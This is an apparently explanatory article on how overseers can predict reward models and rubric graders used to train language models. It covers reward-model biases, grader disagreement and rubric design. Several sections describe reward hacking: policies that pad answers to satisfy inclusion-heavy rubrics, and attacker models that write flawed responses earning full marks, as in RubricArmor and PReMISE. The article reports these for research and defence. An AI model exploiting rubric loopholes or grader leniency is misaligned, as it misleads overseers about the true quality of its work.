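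The results below are for a reward model called FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 and the smallest version of RewardExplainer, on 300 new pairs with three explanations each.

| | RewardExplainer | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the feature raised the reward | 65% | 46% |
| Removing the feature lowered the reward | 59% | 44% |
| Both edits worked | 48% | 36% |
| "Preference prediction accuracy" | 92% | 75% |

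The appendix shows that a language model made the predictions behind the 92%. The model was given one explanation and two responses, and it picked the response that fit the explanation better. Its answer counted as correct if that response had the higher reward. RewardExplainer had just explained the same two responses, and it had been given which one scored higher.

An explanation can pass this test just by describing the winner. For the charity's two answers, "cites a section of the housing act" would identify the higher-scoring one even if the citation had no effect on the score. Hase and colleagues tried to correct for this problem, which is called leakage. The last two rows show how much it could matter, since at least 43% of RewardExplainer's explanations pointed to the right response but failed at least one of the edits.

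The 48% is better evidence because the edits test whether the feature affects the reward. But any movement in the right direction counts, no matter how small, so edits that moved the score up or down at random would pass in both directions a quarter of the time.

Even with a correct explanation of a reward model's scores, an overseer may still have to work out whether the responses are right. In another example, two responses solve 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0. One works through the steps and gets 24, and the other just gives 4. The first scored 4.8 and the second 2.4, and removing the working lowered the first response's score by 3.6 points. The explanation that the reward model favours worked steps seems right. But the answer is −1, so both responses are wrong, and an overseer would notice this only by solving the equation.

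He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair reward models. They collected features that seemed to have misled the reward model, added them to responses that people had rejected, and trained the model to keep scoring those responses lower. For RM-Mistral-7B, accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from more training, but the explanations seem to have added something.

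### Faults in five strong reward models

A developer can also start from a list of suspected biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that Wang and colleagues had searched. Four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fifth was older.

To test for length, they took school maths problems and compared a wrong answer with a short right answer and with a padded version of the right answer. The older reward model could hardly distinguish short right answers from wrong ones, but it usually scored padded right answers above wrong ones. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the right one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. An overseer who had read that reward models favour long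 answers would predict these newer models wrongly.

All five models penalised answers that expressed doubt. When a right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models' scores for an answer also depended on its position in a list of options.

The models also favoured agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Rewards also depended slightly on how much a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

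The researchers tried to remove each fault with a simple correction. They recorded the reward model's internal activity, a long list of numbers **h**, for responses with and without a feature. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction **p**, and the correction subtracts the part of **h** that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

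The constant α sets the strength of the correction. The correction reduced the faults related to length and doubt, and for several models the one related to position, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a point of 70.1%. However, it couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues expect the same difficulty with writing style, and warn that correcting one feature can redirect a bias instead of removing it. An overseer would therefore need a new description of what the reward model favours after a correction.

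### Reward models with readable parts

Some developers try to avoid the search by building reward models that are easier to read. A multi-objective reward model gives a response separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and then combines them. In ArmoRM, a well-known example from 2024, the weights depend on the prompt:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, s_k(x, y)$$

Suppose the charity had such a model, with weights for tenants' questions of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on authority. The plain, correct answer gets 2 for accuracy and 0 for authority, a weighted total of 1.4. The answer with the invented statute gets 1.5 for accuracy and 3 for authority, a weighted total of 1.95. The overseer can see that authority decided the ranking. But she can't see why a false answer got 1.5 for accuracy, because that score comes from a neural network too. To predict the ranking, she would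 have had to predict the separate scores.

Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People or language models name each feature from the texts that activate it. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues put a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model, so that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. An overseer can then see which features contributed to a score, but the names are guesses and may be too broad or wrong.

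Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to trained reward models, with modest success at finding unknown faults. The forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* expresses doubt that its method would find such faults without guidance, because the method missed some features that affected the reward. The post adds that it isn't obvious the method works better than looking at what the model scores highly. Wang and colleagues also tried the approach and found it less fruitful than their search.

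### Whether a list of faults makes the reward predictable

A list of a reward model's faults isn't enough to predict most of its rankings. The list gives the average effect of each feature, but two real responses differ in many features at once, and the effects don't simply add together.

In one of He and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a MacBook has three legs or four. The two responses scored 3.6 and −3.1, a gap of 6.7 points. Adding three features separately to the lower-scoring response raised its reward by 1.5, 5.6 and 5.7 points, or 12.8 in total. Removing the same features separately from the higher-scoring one lowered its reward by only 3.3 points in total. The features overlap, since all three involve explaining what a MacBook is. Summing their separate effects therefore gives almost twice the actual gap when they are added and about half of it when they are removed.

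A list of tendencies can also include some that conflict. He and colleagues compiled 15 general tendencies of RM-Mistral-7B from 100 pairs. The list says that the model favours plain answers with little unnecessary commentary, but also that it sometimes favours extra explanation that adds little information. Both may be true of different prompts, but an overseer comparing a short answer with a padded one wouldn't know which to apply.

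Some faults almost never affect ordinary responses. None of the sampled responses on political opinions had triple spaces, so knowing about this fault would not improve anyone's accuracy on a random set of pairs. The fault matters only if the policy starts to produce triple spaces. Wang and colleagues accept that it may never do so, because such text is very unlike what language models normally write, but they think it is hard to know in advance whether it will.

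A list is much more useful for the weaker claim, that overseers need to know which features training will push towards. An overseer who knows that invented details raise the reward by 2.5 points can watch for them from the first day of training, even if she can't rank two ordinary answers by reward. Before relying on the list, she could test it by using it to predict the results for new contrast pairs. Nobody seems to have tried this with people, so it is unclear how many entries an overseer could remember or how often she would apply them to the wrong topic.

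### What the search can miss

The search reports a feature only if the grader judges it undesirable. If the grader and the reward model share a blind spot, *J(A)* stays at or above 0.5 and the search misses the fault. This could easily happen when both learned from similar data. For example, a grader without knowledge of housing law might accept a false but plausible deadline that a housing lawyer would reject.

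What the method finds also depends on what the sampled responses contain. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting faults in a reward model, such as extra points for answers that begin with "Sure". The first step was most likely to propose the right feature when a fair share of the responses had it and a fair share didn't. If almost none had it, the language model had too few examples to work from. Later variations can produce rarer features, as happened with triple spaces, but that depended on a typo. A policy in training may move much further from ordinary text than a few rounds of variations do.

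The method is unsuitable for finding some faults. The search avoids features that would need major changes to a response, because the contrast pairs would then differ in too many ways. This makes it unsuitable for detecting that a reward model overlooks gaps in long arguments. The similarity to particular models' writing that Fein and colleagues measured would also be hard to find, because calculating it took ten language models and it has no short description that a rewriting model could follow.

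The search reported no candidates for 13 of the 20 topics, but it missed faults in at least five of them. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on every topic, the spaces clearly raised the reward for five of these 13: medical advice, moral dilemmas, creative writing, common misconceptions, and harmless requests that look suspicious.

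## Writing a rubric that people and graders read the same way

An overseer can learn what a rubric rewards by reading it, whereas with a reward model she has to infer this from scores. She may still predict the rubric's scores badly, because they also depend on how the weights combine and how the grader applies each criterion.

### From criteria to a number

In the usual arrangement, the grader answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria that got a yes:

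$$s(x, y) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i$$

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if the grader decides that response *y* meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, and *wᵢ* is the criterion's weight. Developers often divide the sum by the total weight so that the reward runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a rubric for questions about a painkiller gives 5 points for stating the maximum dose, 3 for advising the patient to see a doctor if the pain continues, and 2 for listing side effects.

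| Answer | Dose (5) | Doctor (3) | Side effects (2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | yes | yes | yes | 10 |
| Gives only the dose | yes | no | no | 5 |
| Omits the dose | no | yes | yes | 5 |

The writer gave the dose the largest weight because an overdose is the main danger, but an answer that gives only the dose ties with one that meets the other two criteria. The three criteria are easy to understand, but few people would notice the tie without adding up the weights. The dose needs more than 5 points to outweigh the other two criteria together. Alternatively, the writer could cap the score at 4 for any answer that omits the dose.

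Equal weights would make this rubric worse, because the answer with only the dose would meet one of the three criteria and the answer without it would meet two. Equal weights are common, and both training projects described below use them.

How much a criterion matters in training also depends on what the policy writes. If every sampled answer advises seeing a doctor, all of them get the same 3 points, which cancel out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average and so have no effect on training. The 2 points for side effects still affect it.

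Penalties can have surprising effects too. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write research plans. The reward was the share of rubric items a plan met, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or lacked the required markers. A plan that met nine of its ten items in 760 words would therefore get −0.1, while a short plan that met none would get 0.

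### Why a clear criterion can get an unexpected verdict

Suppose the painkiller's limit is eight tablets in 24 hours, and an answer says to take two tablets up to four times a day. A pharmacist would probably accept that as stating the maximum dose, since it adds up to eight. A strict grader might reject it because the answer never says that eight is the limit. If another answer says not to take more than twelve tablets a day, a literal-minded grader might accept it because it states a maximum, even though the number is dangerously wrong.

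In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a criterion underspecified if a response can satisfy its wording without meeting the intended standard. In one of their examples, a response explained convergence incorrectly but still earned full reward, because the rubric required a definition and didn't specify what a correct one would contain. They distinguish underspecification from leaving a requirement out of the rubric.

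A yes-or-no verdict handles partial fulfilment badly, as in the pharmacist's case, while a scale allows answers in between. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that language models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5 in most cases. However, graders also respond to the numbers themselves. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels, kept their descriptions the same, and converted the resulting scores back. Graders that followed only the descriptions would have given the same scores as before, apart from their usual randomness, but the reversal affected every grader in the study to some degree.

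Some graders' verdicts depend very little on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% flipped in tests with Gemma and 32.2% in tests with Llama, both open-weight models. A grader that gives the same verdict either way is probably judging whether the response seems good. An overseer who predicted its verdicts from the criterion would often be wrong, and rewriting the criterion might change them very little.

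### What small disagreements add up to

Suppose a grader has a 10% chance of reading each criterion differently from an overseer, independently of the other criteria. On a rubric with ten criteria, the two will read all ten the same way only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

A 10% rate of disagreement on each criterion is realistic. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two people and a grader judged 200 yes-or-no criteria. The people agreed with each other on 94.5% of them, and the grader agreed with the first person on 89.5% and the second on 87.0%. If those rates held independently over ten criteria, the two people would agree on all ten 57% of the time, while the grader would agree on all ten with the first person 33% of the time and with the second 25% of the time.

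Many of these mismatches wouldn't change which response wins. Suppose that, by the overseer's reading, one response meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria and another meets six. If each of the grader's verdicts has an independent 10% chance of differing from that reading, the first response wins about 60% of the time, the second wins 16%, and the two tie 24%. The overseer would predict the winner much more reliably than they would predict the full set of verdicts, though a one-point lead is narrow.

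Weights make some grading mistakes matter much more than others. If the grader wrongly rejects the dose in a complete answer about the painkiller, the score drops from 10 to 5, below an answer that gives only the dose and the side effects. The same mistake about side effects would lower the score by 2 points, and the complete answer would still score higher.

In practice, a grader's departures from how people read a rubric are rarely independent of one another. A grader that requires the word "maximum" will reject every answer that expresses the limit in another way. An overseer can deal with such a pattern more easily, because she can predict it once she has noticed it. But since a grader can repeat the same error, its consistency is weak evidence that it agrees with people. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave consistent verdicts on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. That makes its verdicts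 learnable, but a grader that misreads a criterion the same way every time could produce the same figure.

On some rubrics, graders do about as well as people. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) scored students' written answers in economics and medical education. On 91 of 103 criteria, replacing one human rater with a language model didn't lower the group's agreement. Because the best set-up varied, the study still recommends comparing the model with human raters on each task and criterion before using it.

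### Strict graders and lenient experts

Goel and colleagues produced some of the most detailed evidence that people and graders can apply the same rubric differently. A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal from each, along with ten rubric items that a good plan for that goal should meet. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models use to operate software tools, and one of its rubric items required the method to be fully automated.

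The grader also applied seven general guidelines to each item. It checked whether the relevant part of the plan covered everything the item asked for, gave specific details, had no overlooked flaws, justified its choices, avoided needless cost, raised no ethical problems and was consistent with the rest of the plan. An item counted as satisfied only if the plan met all seven.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then judged plans for 100 goals, with three experts on each goal. They worked from the same seven guidelines, with instructions to be strict. Goel and colleagues compared the experts' majority verdicts with those of three language models, using plans the model wrote before and after training.

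| Grader | Agreed when experts marked an item satisfied | Agreed when experts marked a violation | Agreed with experts on which plan was better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31–34% | 96–98% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46–49% | 89–91% | 74% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 22–29% | 95–98% | 75% |

The graders nearly always confirmed a violation, but they accepted fewer than half of the items that experts had accepted. A plan that experts would give eight items out of ten would typically get between two and four from these graders. An overseer who applied the rubric as the experts did would predict scores that were far too high.

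The experts seem to have departed from the written instructions more than the graders did. Goel and colleagues report that the experts generally accepted an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The experts had also rated 84% of the items as at least necessary for a good plan, so they mostly agreed with the rubric's requirements but differed from the graders on how well a plan had to meet them.

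The seven guidelines probably explain much of the gap. A reader sees ten items, but the grader makes seventy judgements. If a plan independently had an 85% chance of passing each guideline, it would pass all seven for a given item only 32% of the time. The graders also agreed with each other more on some guidelines than others. Cohen's kappa was about 0.6 on whether the plan covered everything the item asked for, but mostly below 0.35 on whether it had overlooked flaws or justified its choices.

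A grader that is strict about items can still rank plans well. GPT-5 Thinking rejected the most items that experts had accepted, but it also agreed with experts most closely when asked directly which of two plans was better. The margin of error on those overall agreement figures is about 9 to 11 points, so its lead over Gemini isn't meaningful, but its lead over Claude is probably real. An overseer could allow for a grader that is equally strict with every plan by expecting lower scores, but would have more trouble with one that is strict about some features and lenient about others.

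The grader used in training was a copy of the policy from before training, not one of these three models. The team told it to list a plan's weaknesses first because models of its size tended to be too lenient. Training on its verdicts worked reasonably well, since experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons. But they found those plans less feasible, preferring them on feasibility only 36% of the time. Goel and colleagues suspect that the training grader was poor at judging cost and effort, so its weakness on one guideline may have carried over into the plans.

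### Treating a rubric and its grader as one instrument

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should treat a rubric as the specification of a measuring instrument. The instrument is the rubric together with the grader, so changing the grader or rewording the rubric creates a different instrument. In one example, the rubric requires a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer, but the grader may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics.

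They first check the design of each criterion with five questions:

- Does it measure only one thing?
- Are its conditions free of contradictions?
- Can the grader judge it from the prompt, the response and any material supplied with them?
- Are the conditions for high and low scores concrete?
- Is it clear when the criterion applies?

"States the maximum dose" passes the first two. It may fail the third if the grader doesn't know the right dose, and the fourth because it's unclear whether "two tablets four times a day" would count.

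Their paraphrase test measures how much a criterion's wording affects the results. A language model rewrote each criterion five times, keeping its meaning, and a grader scored the same 500 pairs of responses under every version. Roy and colleagues compared the results from different versions using Spearman's rank correlation. They ran this and other tests on rubrics from six automatic methods, including their own. The table shows results for four of these methods, averaged over four sets of human preferences. Agreement between graders is given as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

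| Source of the rubric | Correlation between rewordings | Pairs with a changed verdict in five runs | Agreement between three graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.70 | 28% | 0.58 |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.60 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Inverse CAI | 0.54 | 38% | 0.56 |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.37 | 14% | 0.32 |

Even the steadiest rubric fell well short of a perfect correlation. Some of the variation may come from the grader's randomness, and some may arise because a language model's paraphrases don't preserve the meaning exactly. But Auto-Rubric gave the most consistent verdicts on repeated runs and was also the most sensitive to rewording, so randomness can't explain all of the variation. A developer who only reran the grader on the original text would have concluded that Auto-Rubric was the most reliable of the four.

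Roy and colleagues also had a language model write responses that would score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. With the PReMISE rubrics, 46.4% of these attempts scored at least 7 out of 10 and violated the intent, as confirmed by a second model. The rubrics from Inverse CAI did worst, at 51.7%, although graders agreed more when using them than when using most of the others. Agreement between graders is therefore poor evidence that a criterion captures what its writer meant.

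Researchers repaired the PReMISE rubrics with a fixed set of edits, such as saying when a criterion applies, listing what the grader must not reward, capping the score, and replacing abstract words with things the grader can observe. The share of attacks that succeeded fell to 36.0%, while agreement between graders fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. When the researchers allowed agreement to fall further, to 0.488, the share of successful attacks dropped to 29.9%. Closing loopholes can therefore make verdicts depend more on which grader applies the rubric.

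Language models did nearly all the work in this study. When three people checked the confirmed attacks, the majority agreed with 72.7% of them, so the true success rates are uncertain. Roy and colleagues did not train a policy on the rubrics or ask anyone to predict the scores.

### Repairing a rubric before training

Yang and colleagues did train policies on repaired rubrics. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model has written for one prompt, and then alternates between attack and repair:

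1. An attacker, also a language model, writes a response that should meet every criterion but is seriously flawed.
2. The grader scores it. If it gets full marks, a separate model checks that the flaw is real and substantially lowers the quality.
3. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision counts only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewing model agrees that the new criteria catch the flaw and that the other valid criteria survive.

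The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted revision. The repair model has to keep each criterion to one requirement, avoid overlaps, and include any facts the grader needs. In the painkiller example, the attack might be the answer that allows twelve tablets a day, and the repair would add the correct limit of eight to the criterion.

On nine sets of response pairs, the original rubrics gave the better response the higher score 70.1% of the time on average, counting ties as half. The best earlier method reached 74.0%, and the repaired rubrics reached 77.1%. The gain came mainly from better criteria rather than more of them, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

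Writing out the flawed response was important. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote responses that met the rubric but weren't deliberately bad. Someone revising a rubric by hand can also try to write a bad answer that earns full marks, which is more demanding than rereading the criteria for weaknesses.

The researchers then trained three small language models on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. They compared results on five measures for each model, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases. GPT-4.1 judged the trained models, so this is evidence of what another language model prefers. Yang and colleagues also warn that mistakes by the model checking the flaws can end up in the rubric. They did not test whether people find the repaired rubrics easier to predict, but putting the right answer into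 a criterion ought to help, since the reader and the grader no longer have to supply it.

### Drafting and revising

These studies support a procedure that a team can carry out with one other person and a spreadsheet.

1. The writer drafts the criteria and weights, adds up the scores for a few invented answers, and tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks.
2. A second person, who has only the rubric, predicts the grader's verdict on every criterion for about 50 responses. She also records her own verdict wherever it differs from her prediction.
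3. The grader scores the same responses, several times if its verdicts vary.
4. The writer compares the two sets of verdicts criterion by criterion and rewrites the criteria that caused trouble.
5. They repeat the comparison after every edit, using some new responses.

Comparing only the total scores would hide a lot, because two opposite mistakes can cancel out. Suppose the painkiller rubric produced these results for 50 answers:

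| Criterion | Both yes | Only the reader predicted yes | Only the grader said yes | Both no | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose | 20 | 10 | 1 | 19 | 78% |
| See a doctor | 39 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 94% |
| Side effects | 17 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 66% |

The disagreements about the dose nearly all go one way, as they did with Goel and colleagues' experts. The grader is stricter than the reader expected, and reading the ten answers should show how. If most of them say "two tablets up to four times a day", the writer can add to the rubric that this counts. The disagreements about side effects go both ways, which suggests that "lists side effects" is too vague. It doesn't specify how many the answer must list, or whether a link to the leaflet is enough.

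Before changing the rubric, the writer has to decide whose reading is right. If she and the second person agree and the grader differs, the wording may need to be more explicit, or the grader may not be good enough. If the second person has misread the rubric and the grader hasn't, changing the grader would be a mistake. Goel and colleagues' graders followed the written standard more closely than the experts did, so a team that adjusted the rubric until the graders matched the experts would have made it more lenient, perhaps without meaning to.

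The revised dose criterion might read: "Says that an adult must not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Two tablets up to four times a day counts. Any other limit fails, and so does telling the patient to follow the packet." This is longer than "states the maximum dose", but it leaves the second person and the grader less to guess.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested which rubric edits make graders agree more with people, using student essays and responses to instructions. Adding representative examples and context tended to increase agreement, while making rubrics more complex tended to reduce it. Graders also agreed more with people where people agreed with one another. A writer can therefore save time by asking two people to apply a draft rubric and rewriting whatever they disagree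 about before giving it to the grader.

The same edit to a rubric can make one grader agree more with people and another agree less. On one set of essays, Huynh and colleagues added context and three scored examples to criteria that the grader judged one at a time. GPT-4o's ranking of the essays moved closer to human raters' rankings on all five qualities measured, while Llama-3.1-70B's moved significantly further away on three. For word choice, the correlation with human rankings rose from 0.45 to 0.55 for GPT-4o and fell from 0.55 to 0.51 for Llama. Even a rubric that follows good general advice therefore needs to be tested with the grader that will supply the reward.

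In these experiments, only the graders got the edited rubrics, while the human scores came from the original ones. This can improve agreement, but an overseer who reads the version written for people would be predicting from a text that the grader never sees. The second person in the procedure should therefore get exactly what the grader gets, including any general guidelines like Goel and colleagues' seven.

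Asking a language model to clarify the rubric doesn't remove the need for a person. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human judgements made graders agree more with one another, but not more with people. Judging each criterion separately is a safer improvement. *RubricEval* (2026) tested graders on 3,486 individual judgements and found that they were more accurate when they judged one criterion at a time than when they worked through a whole checklist.

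The team must repeat the comparison after every edit, even a small one. Edits that look harmless and pass a benchmark can still shift a grader's judgements elsewhere. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a grader can match people well on average while its verdicts on individual items change with the wording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends treating a rubric with reworded sentences or reordered items as a new instrument that needs its own test. By Roy and colleagues' reasoning, a new version of the grader needs its own test too. Each round should include some of the old responses, to check that earlier repairs still work, and some new ones, so that the wording doesn't end up fitting only the first 50.

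With 50 responses, the margin of error on the 78% agreement about the dose is about 11 points. A sample of that size is enough to find a criterion that people and the grader read very differently, but not to show that a rewrite improved agreement from 90% to 93%.

No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure, and it is practical only for rubrics that a team uses many times. Goel and colleagues' machine-learning training set had 6,872 goals, each with its own ten rubric items. Their experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and marking items for 100 goals. At that pace, covering the training set would take more than 15,000 hours. A team with that many rubrics could put a random sample through the procedure and use the results to revise the instructions for the model that writes them. Most of the rubrics would still be used in training without anyone having tried to predict a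 score from them.

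## Simple criteria or detailed ones

A rubric with one criterion, such as "gives the correct deadline", is easy to remember and usually easy to predict, but it gives full marks to an answer that states the correct deadline and then insults the tenant. Twenty yes-or-no criteria could also cover manners, exceptions and sources of help, but they allow over a million different sets of verdicts, and the overseer also has to remember how much each criterion counts. A reward model may capture things nobody thought to write down, but it gives the overseer no list of criteria to read.

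Developers can keep a complicated reward and give people a simplified description of it, or they can make the reward itself simple. Overseers who rely on a simplified description will predict the reward wrongly wherever the description is too coarse. They can predict a simple reward correctly, but it leaves out much of what matters.

### How much detail people can use

Sanneman and Tucker, working with Julie Shah, gave people coarser and finer descriptions of the same reward. One task used a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1. A description divided the squares into between one and eight groups and showed them as a heat map. The researchers formed the groups with a method called the information bottleneck, which maximises

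$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

Here *X* is the square, *Y* its reward and *Z* its group. *I(Y;Z)* is how many bits of information the group gives about the reward. *I(X;Z)*, the description's complexity, is how many bits the group gives about the square. A larger β produces fewer, coarser groups. The study also measured distortion, the average squared error of someone who estimates each reward as accurately as the groups allow.

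Suppose four squares have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.6 and −1.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 bits | 0.748 |
| 1 with 0.8, and −0.6 with −1 | 1 bit | 0.025 |
| 1 with −1, and 0.8 with −0.6 | 1 bit | 0.745 |
| All four separate | 2 bits | 0 |

The two groupings into pairs are equally complex, but one removes nearly all the error and the other almost none. The researchers used this to vary distortion separately from complexity. They made some descriptions deliberately unhelpful, for example by grouping squares by column regardless of their rewards.

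In a second task, people collected coloured samples whose reward depended on how much blue they contained. Each task had 45 participants after exclusions. Each participant saw one description for each of two rewards. They ranked areas or colours by importance, chose the path that would earn the most, and rated their workload on a standard six-question scale. The table shows rank correlations.

| Reward | Distortion and correct ranking | Distortion and quality of path | Complexity and workload |
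|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, rewards falling with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23, not significant |
| Colours, smooth reward | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24, not significant |
| Colours, reward with jumps | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18, not significant |

When the researchers combined the two rewards in each task and allowed for differences between people, complexity did significantly increase workload in both tasks. It still had no significant effect on paths in the colour task. The researchers suggest that some people found the best path by guessing. People also had to transfer information from the heat map to a separate grid, whereas in the other task the heat map covered the grid itself.

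The evidence that badly chosen descriptions mislead people is therefore stronger than the evidence that detailed ones tire them. An overseer who struggles with a description may need one of the same length with a better grouping, rather than a shorter one. Finding that grouping is harder for text, because the method needed the true reward for every square and its exact version becomes slow with many squares. The results also suggested that smooth rewards are easier to simplify, and a reward model that rewards triple spaces on one topic and penalizes them on another is far from smooth.

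### Clear criteria that leave something out

A reward built from readable criteria needs no separate description, but the criteria may be incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The 500 rubrics they sampled had about 26 criteria each.

The study separates two reasons why the reward might rise without the answers getting better. The grader may credit criteria that the answers don't meet, or the answers may meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers to measure grader error. They also compared answers without the rubrics to look for problems the rubrics don't cover.

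Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training grader was rejected by all three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same 25-point increase in medicine as the 7-billion-parameter policy when GPT-4o-mini graded them.

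Both graders made much the same kinds of error throughout training, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other. A third of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria required two things, and the grader gave credit when only one was met. Splitting such criteria in two would make the rubric longer but probably easier to predict.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They had the policy write answers with the rubric, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. The difference between the probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped shrinking partway through training, around when the stronger models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. This sign can't reveal that something is missing from the rubric,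 because it measures progress towards the rubric itself.

Omissions turned out to matter even with the better grader. After the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
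|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as three symptoms or a recommendation to see a doctor, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of inclusion criteria they met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. For a given prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to make more false claims, but not a larger proportion of false claims. The trained model therefore seems to have made more errors mainly because it said more.

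Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for making no false claims. A short, accurate answer with five of the facts scores 6, while a long answer with eight of them and two false claims scores 8. The short answer would win only if the criterion about false claims were worth more than 3 points.

### What the two verdicts show

This experiment shows a risk of relying on readable criteria, but it also supports using them. An overseer could have sorted the criteria before training, added up the weights, and predicted that answers would get longer. She would have had to look at the whole rubric, because predicting verdicts one criterion at a time would not have revealed the imbalance. She could not have done this with a reward model that had the same tendency, because it would have no weighted criteria to add up.

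The judgement that exposed the fault is hard to predict. The models were prompted to give an overall score "weighing all factors as you see fit", and nobody could say beforehand how many useful facts would make up for one error. If developers used that score as the reward, overseers would find the reward harder to predict, and the policy would start to produce answers that exploit the score's weaknesses. The score worked as a check partly because developers had not trained the policy on it.

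The 78.4% is not a neutral measure of quality either. The judging models had no rubric for the individual question, but they were instructed to rate the qualities in the table, pay special attention to factual correctness, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those are largely the faults the rubrics neglected, so instructions that emphasised completeness might have produced a smaller gap. No doctors compared the answers, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once. However, each of the three judging models preferred the original on at least 68% of prompts, and the instructions alone would not easily explain a fall of almost 3 points in conciseness.

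The gap was smaller on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight is on things an answer should avoid. Excluding ties, the models preferred the trained answer when they had the rubric and the original answer when they didn't on 33% of prompts, compared with 70% in the main test. That fits with missing penalties having caused the problem, although the prompts and rubrics also differ in other ways.

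The experiment compared about 26 narrow criteria with a handful of broad ones. Broad criteria such as "factual correctness" and "relevance" are easier to remember, but they leave most of the decision to the grader, so scores can be harder to predict from a short list than from a long one.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated the same choice. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares a law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a law against driving at an excessive speed. The first is a rule because lawmakers decide what it forbids before anyone drives, while the second is a standard because a court decides afterward what counts as excessive.

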